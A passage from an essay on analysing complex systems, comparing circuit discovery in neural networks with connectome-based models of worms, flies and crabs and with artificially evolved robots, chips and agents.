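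Tan and colleagues also tested the methods when they could choose no more connections than the planted circuit contained. A median of 71 per cent of the connections ACDC chose were correct, and it found 56 per cent of those in the circuit. In the network with 1,000 connections, a method with exactly those scores would choose 45 connections, 32 of them correct, and miss the circuit's other 25. This is far better than chance, but not good enough to reconstruct an algorithm in which every step matters.

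Planted algorithms may also be a poor guide to what training produces by itself. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover readable programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. They first converted each network into a program that, given one simplifying assumption, behaves identically. They then deleted everything that made little difference and replaced complicated operations with simple ones where they could. For one network, which had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, the conversion produced 16,201,616 lines, and simplification reduced them to three. The simplified program counts how often each character occurs and picks the one with the highest count.

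The researchers counted a program as successful if its predictions matched the network's on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained the networks on strings of up to about 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. Some networks learned to handle the longer strings on eight tasks, such as sorting and copying, and the researchers recovered a program for each task. They also recovered programs for nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as correct nesting of brackets. They recovered no programs from networks that could not handle longer strings.

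This is good evidence that training sometimes produces a network with a short analysis, at least when the task has a short solution. A match of 90 per cent still leaves some behaviour unexplained. The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues think the networks that could not handle longer strings relied on a tangle of rules of thumb, for which no short program exists. But their method can fail for other reasons. It recovered programs for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not three, because the network for three did not satisfy the simplifying assumption. It seems unlikely that only this network had no short program.

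### Many explanations of one network

Benchmarks with planted circuits assume that each network has one right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by searching very small networks for every explanation that would satisfy the usual criteria. Their main example was a network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

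They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Often more than one gate fits. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Each choice affects which labels are possible for later units. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, which made 45,543 interpretations in all.

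The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might carry it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and checks whether both results are true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", and checks whether either is true. The algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ. If both inputs are 1, for example, "A or B" is true, while both of the other algorithm's intermediate results are false. To test whether the network used an algorithm, the researchers patched the activations that supposedly represented an intermediate result and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 different ways in total to map them onto the network.

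When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units in each hidden layer of their networks from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

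The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest, because a working circuit with a harmless but useless unit added counts as another circuit. Still, the two XOR algorithms describe different intermediate steps, and the usual tests cannot distinguish between them.

The network's weights are known, and so is its output for any input. The explanations differ in how they summarise the weights. An investigator can use any explanation that passes the tests to answer what-if questions similar to those the tests covered. But a passed test does not show that the network computes XOR by one algorithm rather than the other. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

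In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also consider a stricter criterion, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving anything out. This might eliminate many candidates, since most of the explanations they found ignore part of the network.

A low score on a planted benchmark is harder to interpret if the network has several working circuits, because a method that misses planted connections may have found a different circuit that works equally well. In tests by Tan and colleagues, both versions of subnetwork probing preserved the networks' behaviour better than the researchers' new method did, but neither was clearly better at finding the planted connections.

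In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found many different circuits in real language models too, but their result was more reassuring. They studied how five models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, performed a copying task. If the sequence A B C D appeared and A B C came up again later, the model had to predict D. They ran ACDC repeatedly on sequences of common, rare and moderately common words, and obtained 75 circuits.

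ACDC found circuits with different connections for rare and common words, but it seems to have picked out different parts of one redundant mechanism. Connections it found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the text or by recalling a memorised pair, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the two tasks relied on different components, and their tests correctly found two mechanisms. The tests could still have missed small differences in the language models, or differences inside a single component. They also depended on keeping only the connections claimed to be part of a circuit.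 Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, as researchers commonly do, made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were.

### Access to networks and to brains

These studies would have been impossible with brains. Jonas and Kording disabled 3,510 transistors one at a time, each in an exact copy of the undamaged chip. A neuroscientist who destroyed one neuron in each of 3,510 animals would be comparing 3,510 slightly different brains. Destroying a neuron is also permanent, and other parts of the brain may take over its function.

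Even a perfect connectome gives much less information than a network's weights. Kyllmann and Keesey consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. A connectome leaves out the strength of the connections, and because it records one brain at one moment, it does not show how learning changes them. It also does not show how easily each neuron fires or which chemicals are altering its responses. Researchers have to measure all this separately in living animals, usually not in the one whose brain they mapped.

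Exact recording removes a doubt that neuroscientists always face about why responses vary. If a network gives two different outputs, its input or weights must have differed, unless its programmers added randomness on purpose, and researchers can trace the difference through every layer. When a neuron responds differently to the same picture on two occasions, the cause may be random noise, the animal's attention or a signal from an unrecorded neuron.

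Unlimited intervention makes it easier to catch mistakes as well as to make discoveries. Méloux and colleagues could show that an explanation was not unique by testing all its rivals on the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues could try a circuit found with rare words on common ones, knowing that the model had not changed in between. A researcher who thinks a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong can disable it in the simulated chip and load another game.

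## Attempts to account for a whole nervous system

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. Adult hermaphrodites, the usual sex, all have the same 302 neurons, so researchers can name each neuron and find it again in another worm. John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, but it was not quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. Researchers have since corrected and extended the map several times. Yet *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

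### Why the wiring was not enough

Sar and colleagues use a version of the map with 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that another detects, and 890 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between two cells. Like any connectome, it gives only the number of contacts between two neurons, not the strength of their connections.

The worm's wiring diagram doesn't even show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. This matters because two neurons that excite each other can keep each other active, while two that inhibit each other tend to take turns being active. Modellers commonly assume that 26 of the worm's neurons inhibit others and the rest excite them, but Sar and colleagues note that there is little direct electrical evidence for this. Estimates based on gene activity, computer models and experiments often conflict. Morrison and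 Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, give the example of the connection from the neuron RIM to the neuron AVB, which one study labels excitatory and another inhibitory. Some connections have the molecular machinery for both excitation and inhibition.

In most animals, neurons signal with spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing pulses. Most worm neurons instead raise or lower their voltage smoothly. A modeller therefore needs to know how each connection's effect changes with voltage and how quickly the connection acts. Haspel and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that without such information nobody could work out the dynamics of even two neurons from the wiring diagram.

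Neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells the neurons do not touch. A map of contacts between neurons does not show these signals.

A neuron's role can change with the animal's circumstances. The sensory neuron AWC, for example, can help the worm approach a smell or avoid it. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles, 2025) cites recordings in which 20 to 30 per cent of the worm's neurons changed how they related to behaviour between the first and second halves of a single session. Worms can also learn within a minute.

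### An atlas of signals

The most direct way to find out how one neuron affects another is to activate the first and watch the second. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons responded to purple light and glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light at one neuron, chosen mostly at random, and recorded the others. They recorded 113 worms, awake but held still, for up to 40 minutes each.

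They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and tested 23,433 ordered pairs, or 66 per cent of those possible. In 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent), activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Many of the other pairs passed neither the test for a response nor a separate test for the absence of one, so they cannot all be counted as unconnected. A response does not require a direct connection. The shortest route through the wiring between the neurons in a responding pair averaged 2.1 steps.

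To compare the results with the anatomy, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using the number of synapses to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to set its sign. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the predictions were poor overall. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average response, was below 0. Agreement improved when the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding any connections, but it was still poor.

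Some of the disagreement came from signals outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that could not normally release many of the drifting substances that carry these signals. These worms had fewer responding pairs of neurons, and their responses matched the anatomy better. In ordinary worms, activating a neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs that seemed to communicate only through these substances, sometimes in less than a second.

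The comparison tests the wiring together with the simulation's assumptions about timing and about how neurons respond to their inputs. Yezerets and colleagues describe another model, restricted to anatomical connections, whose makers reported that it captured the effects of stimulating single neurons well. A poor match may therefore partly reflect a poor model. But Randi and colleagues also found, without a simulation, many directly connected pairs of neurons with no measurable response.

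A simulation built from the atlas's measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the anatomical models did. The atlas is limited, though, because the genetic changes slowed the worms to about 0.02 millimetres per second from the usual 0.15, and because the researchers activated only one neuron at a time. If a neuron responds only when two others are active together, the atlas would show no connection to it from either of them.

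### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues plan to fill this gap with an input-output function for each neuron, a rule that predicts its activity from the recent activity of the cells that influence it. Their simulation would also include the worm's muscles, body and environment. They estimate that one automated microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year.

Testing every combination of neurons separately would take too long. The worm's 302 neurons form 302 × 301 / 2 = 45,451 pairs and 302 × 301 × 300 / 6 = 4,545,100 triples. At one combination per worm, testing with one microscope would take less than a year for the pairs, 91 years for the triples and about 6,800 years for the groups of four.

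The proposal is to test random combinations of neurons instead. Each neuron in a worm would have a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch, and a flash of light would activate all the neurons that had one. About 13 per cent of worms would have no switches and serve as controls, 72 per cent would have one to three (Haspel and colleagues put this at about 80 per cent), and the rest would have more. In a year's supply of 50,000 worms, any given pair of neurons would have switches in the same worm about twice on average, though other neurons in that worm would usually have them too. Any given set of three would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of occurring together in even one worm.

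The researchers therefore fill in the combinations they never test by assuming that a neuron's output is approximately a sum of K terms, f(x) = W₁g₁(x) + … + W_K g_K(x). Here x is the activity of the neuron's inputs, each g is a known function, such as the activity of one input or the product of two, and each W is a weight to estimate from the data. A neuron with 30 inputs has 30 single inputs, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so 4,525 terms would cover every interaction between up to three inputs. A single experiment provides information about many of these terms.

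Haspel and colleagues say that nobody knows how large K should be, and use 10,000 as a working figure. They assume that 10 seconds of recording is enough to estimate one weight if the inputs vary independently. They multiply this by 9 because some inputs will rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a response, though stimulating neurons at random reduces this problem. The total is 10,000 × 10 × 9 = 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours, which they could spread over 900 worms. Their paper mistakenly gives the total as 250 days.

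By the same formula, whether researchers can measure the worm's nervous system depends less on how many neurons it has than on how many inputs interact at once. Because of drifting signals, a neuron might have far more than 30 inputs. If all 301 other neurons influenced it, there would be about 4.5 million terms with up to three inputs, and estimating them would take 13 years of recording, which is still possible if several microscopes share the work. But if a neuron had just 30 inputs and every possible combination of them had its own effect, there would be about a billion terms. Estimating those would take some 3,000 years, and the plan would fail. Asking how many inputs interact at once is close to Simon's question of how nearly decomposable the system is, but applied to single neurons.

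Other assumptions may cause problems. The formula ignores that a neuron's output levels off or cuts out at extremes, though Haspel and colleagues argue that this should not change the amount of data needed by much. The suggested experiments use paralysed worms, but the resulting functions would have to hold in moving ones. The plan also leaves out learning and other behaviour that takes longer than a few minutes.

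If the plan worked, researchers would have a complete simulation of the worm's nervous system but would still have to discover how it worked. Jonas and Kording were in the same position with the microprocessor, and Kording also co-wrote the worm proposal. Haspel and colleagues recognise this, and describe a validated simulation as a first step that would let researchers test explanations quickly and cheaply.

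In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) similarly propose combining the fly connectome, which shows which neurons can affect each other, with experiments that would measure how strongly they do. They call the result an effectome. Because most pairs of neurons in the fly have no direct connection, the connectome greatly reduces the number of effects to estimate.

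### What current models of the worm reproduce

Until someone carries out such a plan, modellers have to combine the wiring with whatever recordings exist. Morrison and Young model 15 neurons that help to decide whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The activity x_i of each one changes according to

τ dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + β Σ W_ij (x_j − x_i) + Σ A_ij σ(x_j).

The first term on the right describes the neuron by itself, which in the basic version settles at either a low or a high level of activity. The second represents gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level. The third represents synapses, which act only when the sending neuron's activity is above its average (σ replaces negative values with zero). The sizes of the gap junctions come from the connectome, while the strengths and signs of the synapses come from fitting the model to 22 recordings of worms.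 The constant τ sets the overall speed.

Like real worms, the model switches irregularly between forward and backward states, and it stays in each for about as long as they do. The model suggests that coordinated switching depends on both gap junctions and synapses. The neurons that drive forward movement still switch on and off without gap junctions, but no longer together, while without synapses they stay together but do not switch clearly. Some simulated ablations also match experiments. For example, removing the AIB neurons lengthens periods of forward movement in both the model and living worms.

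Other results don't match those from real worms. Removing AIB makes real worms reverse less often, but does not have this effect in the model. When Morrison and Young imitated the effect of a burst of heat on several sensory neurons, the model reversed more, as real worms do. But it went back to normal as soon as the stimulus ended, whereas real worms continue to reverse more for some time. In the model, activating a forward neuron always inhibits the backward neurons, while in the experiments for the signal-propagation atlas it sometimes excites them. Morrison and Young think this is because signals in a real worm also travel through neurons outside the group of 15.

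The model of the 15 neurons also relies on the activity of up to 112 other neurons, taken directly from recordings of a real worm. In the animal, many of these other neurons receive signals back from the 15, so the recordings may already contain traces of the switches the model is supposed to produce. The model is best understood as a partial account of how the 15 neurons respond to the rest of the nervous system. It does not explain why the rest behaves as it does.

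Models that cover more of the worm usually reproduce less of its activity. Morrison and Young describe BAAIWorm, which joins a detailed model of the nervous system to a simulated body. The simulated worm moves towards a target, but does not switch irregularly between moving forwards and backwards the way a real worm does.

Yezerets and colleagues take a more statistical approach, describing a worm's neural activity with ten patterns of interaction whose contributions vary from moment to moment. Models fitted to individual worms accounted for 70 to 86 per cent of the variation in the recordings. This suggests that much of what the neurons do together can be described fairly briefly, at least while a worm is repeating a few simple behaviours. But the patterns summarise recorded activity and do not show what removing a neuron would do.

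The wiring may also have a short description. Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, treats signals as following the strongest available route instead of adding up over all routes. He analyses five networks this way, and each reduces to a few dominant feedback loops, some of which match circuits biologists already knew. Experiments would be needed to establish whether these loops control the worm's behaviour.

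### Emulating worms and flies

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it reproduces a system's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs. They report that models of the worm reproduce particular behaviours and models of the fly's brain reproduce the activity of some known circuits, but that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers also do not know which biological details an emulation needs.

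Fly research has moved quickly since then. The connectome of an adult female fly's brain, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons, far more than the worm has, but the fly's wiring seems to be unusually informative. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a very simple model of the whole brain built by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by one constant. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, experimenters have confirmed predictions of this model by silencing and activating neurons in living flies.

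Researchers can also fill in missing connection strengths by guessing what a circuit is for. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report, describes a model of the fly's visual system that combined the connectome with the assumption that the circuit detects motion. After training on that task, the model's neurons behaved much like those recorded in real flies. At a conference in November 2026, members of the same team extended this approach to walking with a model that connected a map of the fly's nerve cord to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When the virtual fly turned, certain neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that in living flies, and activating those neurons made it turn.

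Lifelike movement by itself is much weaker evidence. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. The training had made up for the mismatch between the worm's brain and the fly's body. Mineault makes a similar point about popular demonstrations in which a fly's connectome plays a video game. In many of them, a flexible trained program produces most of the behaviour. The maker of one demonstration told him that it had overlearned a single piece of music and could not play others.

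A copy that only has to behave correctly under ordinary conditions is too easy to make. The models of sugar sensing and turning are more convincing because researchers changed particular neurons in them and got results like those in real flies.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Behaviour is a poor guide to what happens inside an animal, partly because very different circuits can produce similar behaviour. The best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have studied it for decades and know its connections well. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating cycle in which a pacemaker group of neurons fires first and inhibits two other groups, which then recover at different speeds and fire in turn.

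In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled this circuit with one model neuron for each group. They prepared several versions of each neuron, with different amounts of the ion channels that control its electrical behaviour, and several possible strengths for each synapse. They simulated every combination, more than 20 million in all. About 450,000 of them, or 2 per cent, produced rhythms within the range that biologists had measured in lobsters. Some of these circuits produced almost indistinguishable rhythms despite having very different amounts of ion channels and strengths of synapses.

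Measurements in animals support this result from models. David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder (2006) found that three potassium currents in the same identified neuron varied two- to fourfold between crabs. Goaillard and colleagues (2009) found that synapse strengths and the activity of ion channel genes also varied considerably. Several of these quantities, however, were strongly correlated with one another and with features of the rhythm.

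These correlations create a problem for anyone who combines data from many animals. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 12. An animal with strengths of 2 and 6 has the rhythm, and so does one with 6 and 2. Their average strengths are 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so a model of the average animal would not produce the rhythm. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues (2002) found a realistic case when they averaged the settings of many versions of a model neuron that all fired one spike per burst. The resulting neuron fired three to five spikes per burst.

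Haspel and colleagues want to create a thousand simulated worms that vary as much as real ones do, drawing each worm's settings from the range of measured values. If they drew the settings separately for each neuron, they could easily combine values that never occur together and do not work together. They list as an open question whether correlations between neurons' settings matter in the worm. Their experiments would stimulate only a few neurons in each animal, which makes it difficult to learn how one neuron's properties vary with another's.

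The crab results also affect what it means to ask for the mechanism of a behaviour. A pacemaker and two groups that recover at different speeds provide a good general explanation of the pyloric rhythm, even in crabs with very different ion channels. But this explanation doesn't predict the effect of every change. Whether halving the strength of a certain synapse would stop the rhythm, for example, may depend on the crab. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues found that warming the ganglion from 7 to 23 degrees sped up the rhythm but preserved the relative timing of the three groups. At higher temperatures the rhythm became irregular or stopped, and its timing varied more between animals, which revealed differences between circuits that had looked the same under ordinary conditions.

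So anyone who asks for "the" mechanism has to specify whether they mean one that all crabs share or the exact workings of one crab. The circuits themselves differ between crabs, whereas Méloux and colleagues found several explanations that fitted a single artificial network whose weights were known.

### Missing data and the choice of standard

A full analysis of the worm may still be possible in principle. Researchers have never had all the measurements needed to build a working copy, so their failure to build one is only weak evidence that it can't be done. The atlas strengthens the case that missing measurements explain the failure, because predictions improved when Randi and colleagues replaced assumptions about the connections with measurements. If a simulation built from complete measurements still failed, that would be much stronger evidence of a deeper obstacle.

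An exact copy of a particular worm may be impossible in practice, however. Testing all 45,451 pairs of neurons, at 30 seconds each, would take almost 16 days without a break. A worm lives for only two or three weeks, and its nervous system changes in that time. Mapping its synapses with an electron microscope also requires killing it. Researchers have to combine results from many animals, so the realistic goal is a population of simulated worms that behaves like a population of real ones. It would be a mistake to require a single correct set of values for the species, because such a set probably doesn't exist.

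Even a successful copy would not tell us whether the worm has an analysis short enough for people to use. The account of the pyloric rhythm and Morrison and Young's account of switching give some reason for hope, since each explains a behaviour with a few principles. But each covers only one small circuit or group of neurons, and nobody has shown that the rest of the worm can be divided up in the same way. A similar question arises for larger brains, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large AI models that predict the brain's responses will help them understand how it works.

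People who study artificial networks never need to average over individuals. As with the crabs, though, a detailed account of one network may be wrong for another that started training from different random weights, even if both perform the task equally well.

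## Experiments with artificially evolved programs, circuits and agents

Researchers can evolve programs, circuits and agents to check whether selection produces designs that resist analysis. They can also repeat the evolution under different conditions to see what changes.

### A robot that collects cans

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for Robby, a simulated robot that collects soda cans on a ten-by-ten grid. Robby has no memory and detects only what is in its own square and the four squares next to it. On each turn it can move one square north, south, east or west, move in a random direction, pick up a can or do nothing. Each of the five squares may be empty, hold a can or be a wall, so there are 3^5 = 243 possible situations. Robby's "genome" is a list of 243 digits that gives one action for each situation. With seven possible actions,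 there are about 2 × 10^205 possible genomes.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated the simulation. After about 800 generations, the best robots began to outscore a sensible strategy written by a human programmer, and they eventually scored 480 points to its 420. Some of them stopped on a can and then walked away without picking it up, which looked foolish. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen watched the robots' overall behaviour and found that a can left in place marks a spot where there are more cans to collect, which makes up for the robot's lack of memory.

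For example, suppose three cans lie in a row from west to east and Robby is on the middle one. If it picks up this can and then goes west for the next, the eastern can will be two squares away, too far to detect, and Robby may never return for it. Four rules avoid the problem:

- On a can, with cans to the west and east: move west.
- On a can, with another can only to the east: pick up the can.
- On an empty square, with a can only to the east: move east.
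- On a can, with no others nearby: pick up the can.

Robby then goes to the western can and works its way back along the row, collecting all three cans in six turns. If the second rule were "move east" instead, Robby would go west, return to the middle can, detect cans on both sides and go west again, moving back and forth for ever without collecting anything. The first rule saves a can in the original genome but leads to this loop in the altered one, so nobody can say what it contributes without knowing the other rules.

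The real genomes are much more entangled than this. The best robot used its markers slightly differently in different situations, and Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe these uses as separately evolved tricks. When much of the grid was empty, the robot also followed the walls, turned inwards when it detected a can, cleared the area (using markers where possible) and went back to the south wall. No section of the genome is reserved for markers or for following walls, so a change to one strategy also affects the other. This makes it hard to infer how the change will affect the score.

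Adding a few extra walls in random places made Robby's average score collapse. This is probably partly because some of the robot's rules had never been tested by selection. On the original grid, walls occur only around the edge, so Robby can meet just 128 of the 243 situations: 32 in the interior, 64 along the sides and 32 in the corners. Extra walls can bring 34 of the other 115 rules into use, for example when Robby has walls on opposite sides. (In the remaining 81, Robby would be inside a wall.) A robot that follows walls may also treat a wall in the middle of the grid as the edge. Someone who knew the strategy could therefore have predicted that extra walls would lower the score, but not by how much.

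Robby is the main example in the argument that selection can produce designs no unaided person could understand. By some standards, Robby is still very easy to analyse, because anyone can copy the genome and find the robot's next move by reading one digit. The difficulty is in explaining how the digits produce the score. A computer could help a great deal by testing all 1,458 ways to change one rule and the roughly one million ways to change two. The results would show how far the effects of two changes differ from the sum of their separate effects. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe the interactions between rules but do not measure them, so it remains unclear how much of Robby's behaviour a simpler account could capture.

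### A chip that tells two tones apart

Robby's behaviour depends only on its genome and the grid, but an evolved physical device can make use of any property of its material. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections can be changed by software. Thompson used 100 of the chip's cells, each able to act as a logic gate and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they were connected.

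The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. The cells respond within a few billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings and tested each circuit on the real chip for five seconds. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

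To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a random cell, fixed its output at a constant value and retested the circuit. If performance fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise, it left the output fixed. The method is much like pruning a neural network to find a circuit, and it had a similar problem. Some cells had so little effect that the program detected no loss when it fixed any one of them, but fixing all of them together caused noticeable errors. Thompson had to check these cells by watching the output for several minutes at a time.

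Thompson was left with 32 cells that the circuit needed. A few of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of these cells at a constant value severely damaged performance. He suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius recorded in the laboratory during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

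Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. They could not record every cell. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, notes that test equipment can reach only a small region of such chips, and connecting a probe sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. Thompson and Layzell instead combined several kinds of evidence, including the chip's power consumption, simulations and the circuit's evolutionary ancestors.

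The researchers found that the circuit measures the length of each pulse in the tone. The input stays high for 500 millionths of a second in each cycle of the slow tone and for 50 millionths in each cycle of the fast one. Strangely, the circuit does nothing during the pulse. All its feedback loops settle almost at once, and the researchers saw no activity in any of them, even with a detector they built on the chip to catch very brief signals. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, the output is correct for the pulse's length.

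They explained most of what happens in that time. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and the way it starts depends on how long the pulse lasted. Two other parts turn this difference into a steady output, a step the researchers reproduced in a simulation. The puzzling unconnected cells lie along or next to the paths between these parts and affect the timing of the signals. An early ancestor of the circuit helped the researchers work this out, because it oscillated at one of two frequencies after a pulse, depending on the pulse's length. Evolution later added a way of turning the oscillation into a steady signal.

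Thompson and Layzell could not explain how an inactive circuit retained a trace of the pulse's length. They ruled out several possibilities, including heat produced by the circuit itself, and guessed that some unidentified part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Even without an explanation, they considered it highly unlikely that the circuit would suddenly fail after working for a long time, because every pulse returns it to the same stable logical state.

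Thompson and Layzell explained all but one step of how the chip works, despite its reputation as a design that nobody can understand. The remaining step depends on a fact about the silicon that better measurements might reveal. The chip is therefore weak evidence that selection produces designs too complicated to analyse, and much better evidence that a wiring diagram can leave out something essential, as the worm's does.

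More recent chips have the same problem. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a set frequency and then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Artificial neural networks rarely depend on their hardware like this, because engineers design digital computers so that small physical differences between chips don't affect the results. A trained network's weights file therefore leaves out far less of what determines its behaviour than Thompson's 1,800 bits did.

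### An agent that catches circles

The most thorough analysis of an evolved design is Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), which studies a simulated agent with 14 neurons. The agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. Seven sensors measure the distance to the object along different lines. A genetic algorithm selected agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds, and the best one scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

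Each neuron's state s_i changes according to

τ_i ds_i/dt = −s_i + Σ w_ji σ(s_j + θ_j) + I_i,

where τ_i sets how quickly the neuron responds, w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θ_j is that neuron's bias, σ is an S-shaped function and I_i is the input from a sensor. (The sensory neurons also have an adjustable gain.) Together with the horizontal and vertical position of the object, the 14 neurons make a system of 16 variables.

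Beer first studied the agent's behaviour. It centres itself under an object, moves back and forth beneath it, and then either stays or moves away. He tested it with shapes that were not used during its evolution and found that it responds mainly to width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent generally caught objects narrower than about 33, but it also caught some that were about 40 units wide.

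To explain this, Beer plotted how the agent, the object and one neuron changed together over many trials. The paths formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those on the right, which wound around each other as the agent moved back and forth. The agent caught an object when the two bundles met in the middle and merged. With wider objects, the bundles crossed fewer times before they separated. At a width of about 40, they happened to merge at an earlier crossing, which explained the odd catches. Beer predicted that the agent would also catch objects in two ranges of width beyond that of the diamonds, and tests confirmed both.

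He then asked what produced these paths. For every position of an object, he calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move if the object stayed there. The resulting map shows where the agent tends to move towards an object and where it tends to move away. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots the middle and moves back and forth. Wider objects enlarge the regions in which the agent moves away.

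Finally, Beer traced the map to the five neurons between the sensors and the motors. Removing one of them only reduced the agent's success with circles from 95 to 89 per cent. Adding up the separate effects of the other four gave a close approximation to the whole map. He also found a connection that seemed to stop the agent's last sideways movement under a circle. He predicted that blocking this connection at just the right moment would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

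Beer could therefore use his account to correctly answer what-if questions about the objects and the network, although he found no neuron or group of neurons that detected circles or represented width. He also could not find a definite moment of decision. When he swapped a circle for a diamond in mid-fall, small differences in the timing of the swap could change the outcome until very late in the trial.

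As with the thermostat, explaining the agent did not require a part for each operation. But the agent did have some modularity. Beer could separate the agent from its environment and the agent's long-term tendencies from its delays, and the effects of four neurons were nearly additive. An agent in which none of these separations worked would have been much harder to explain.

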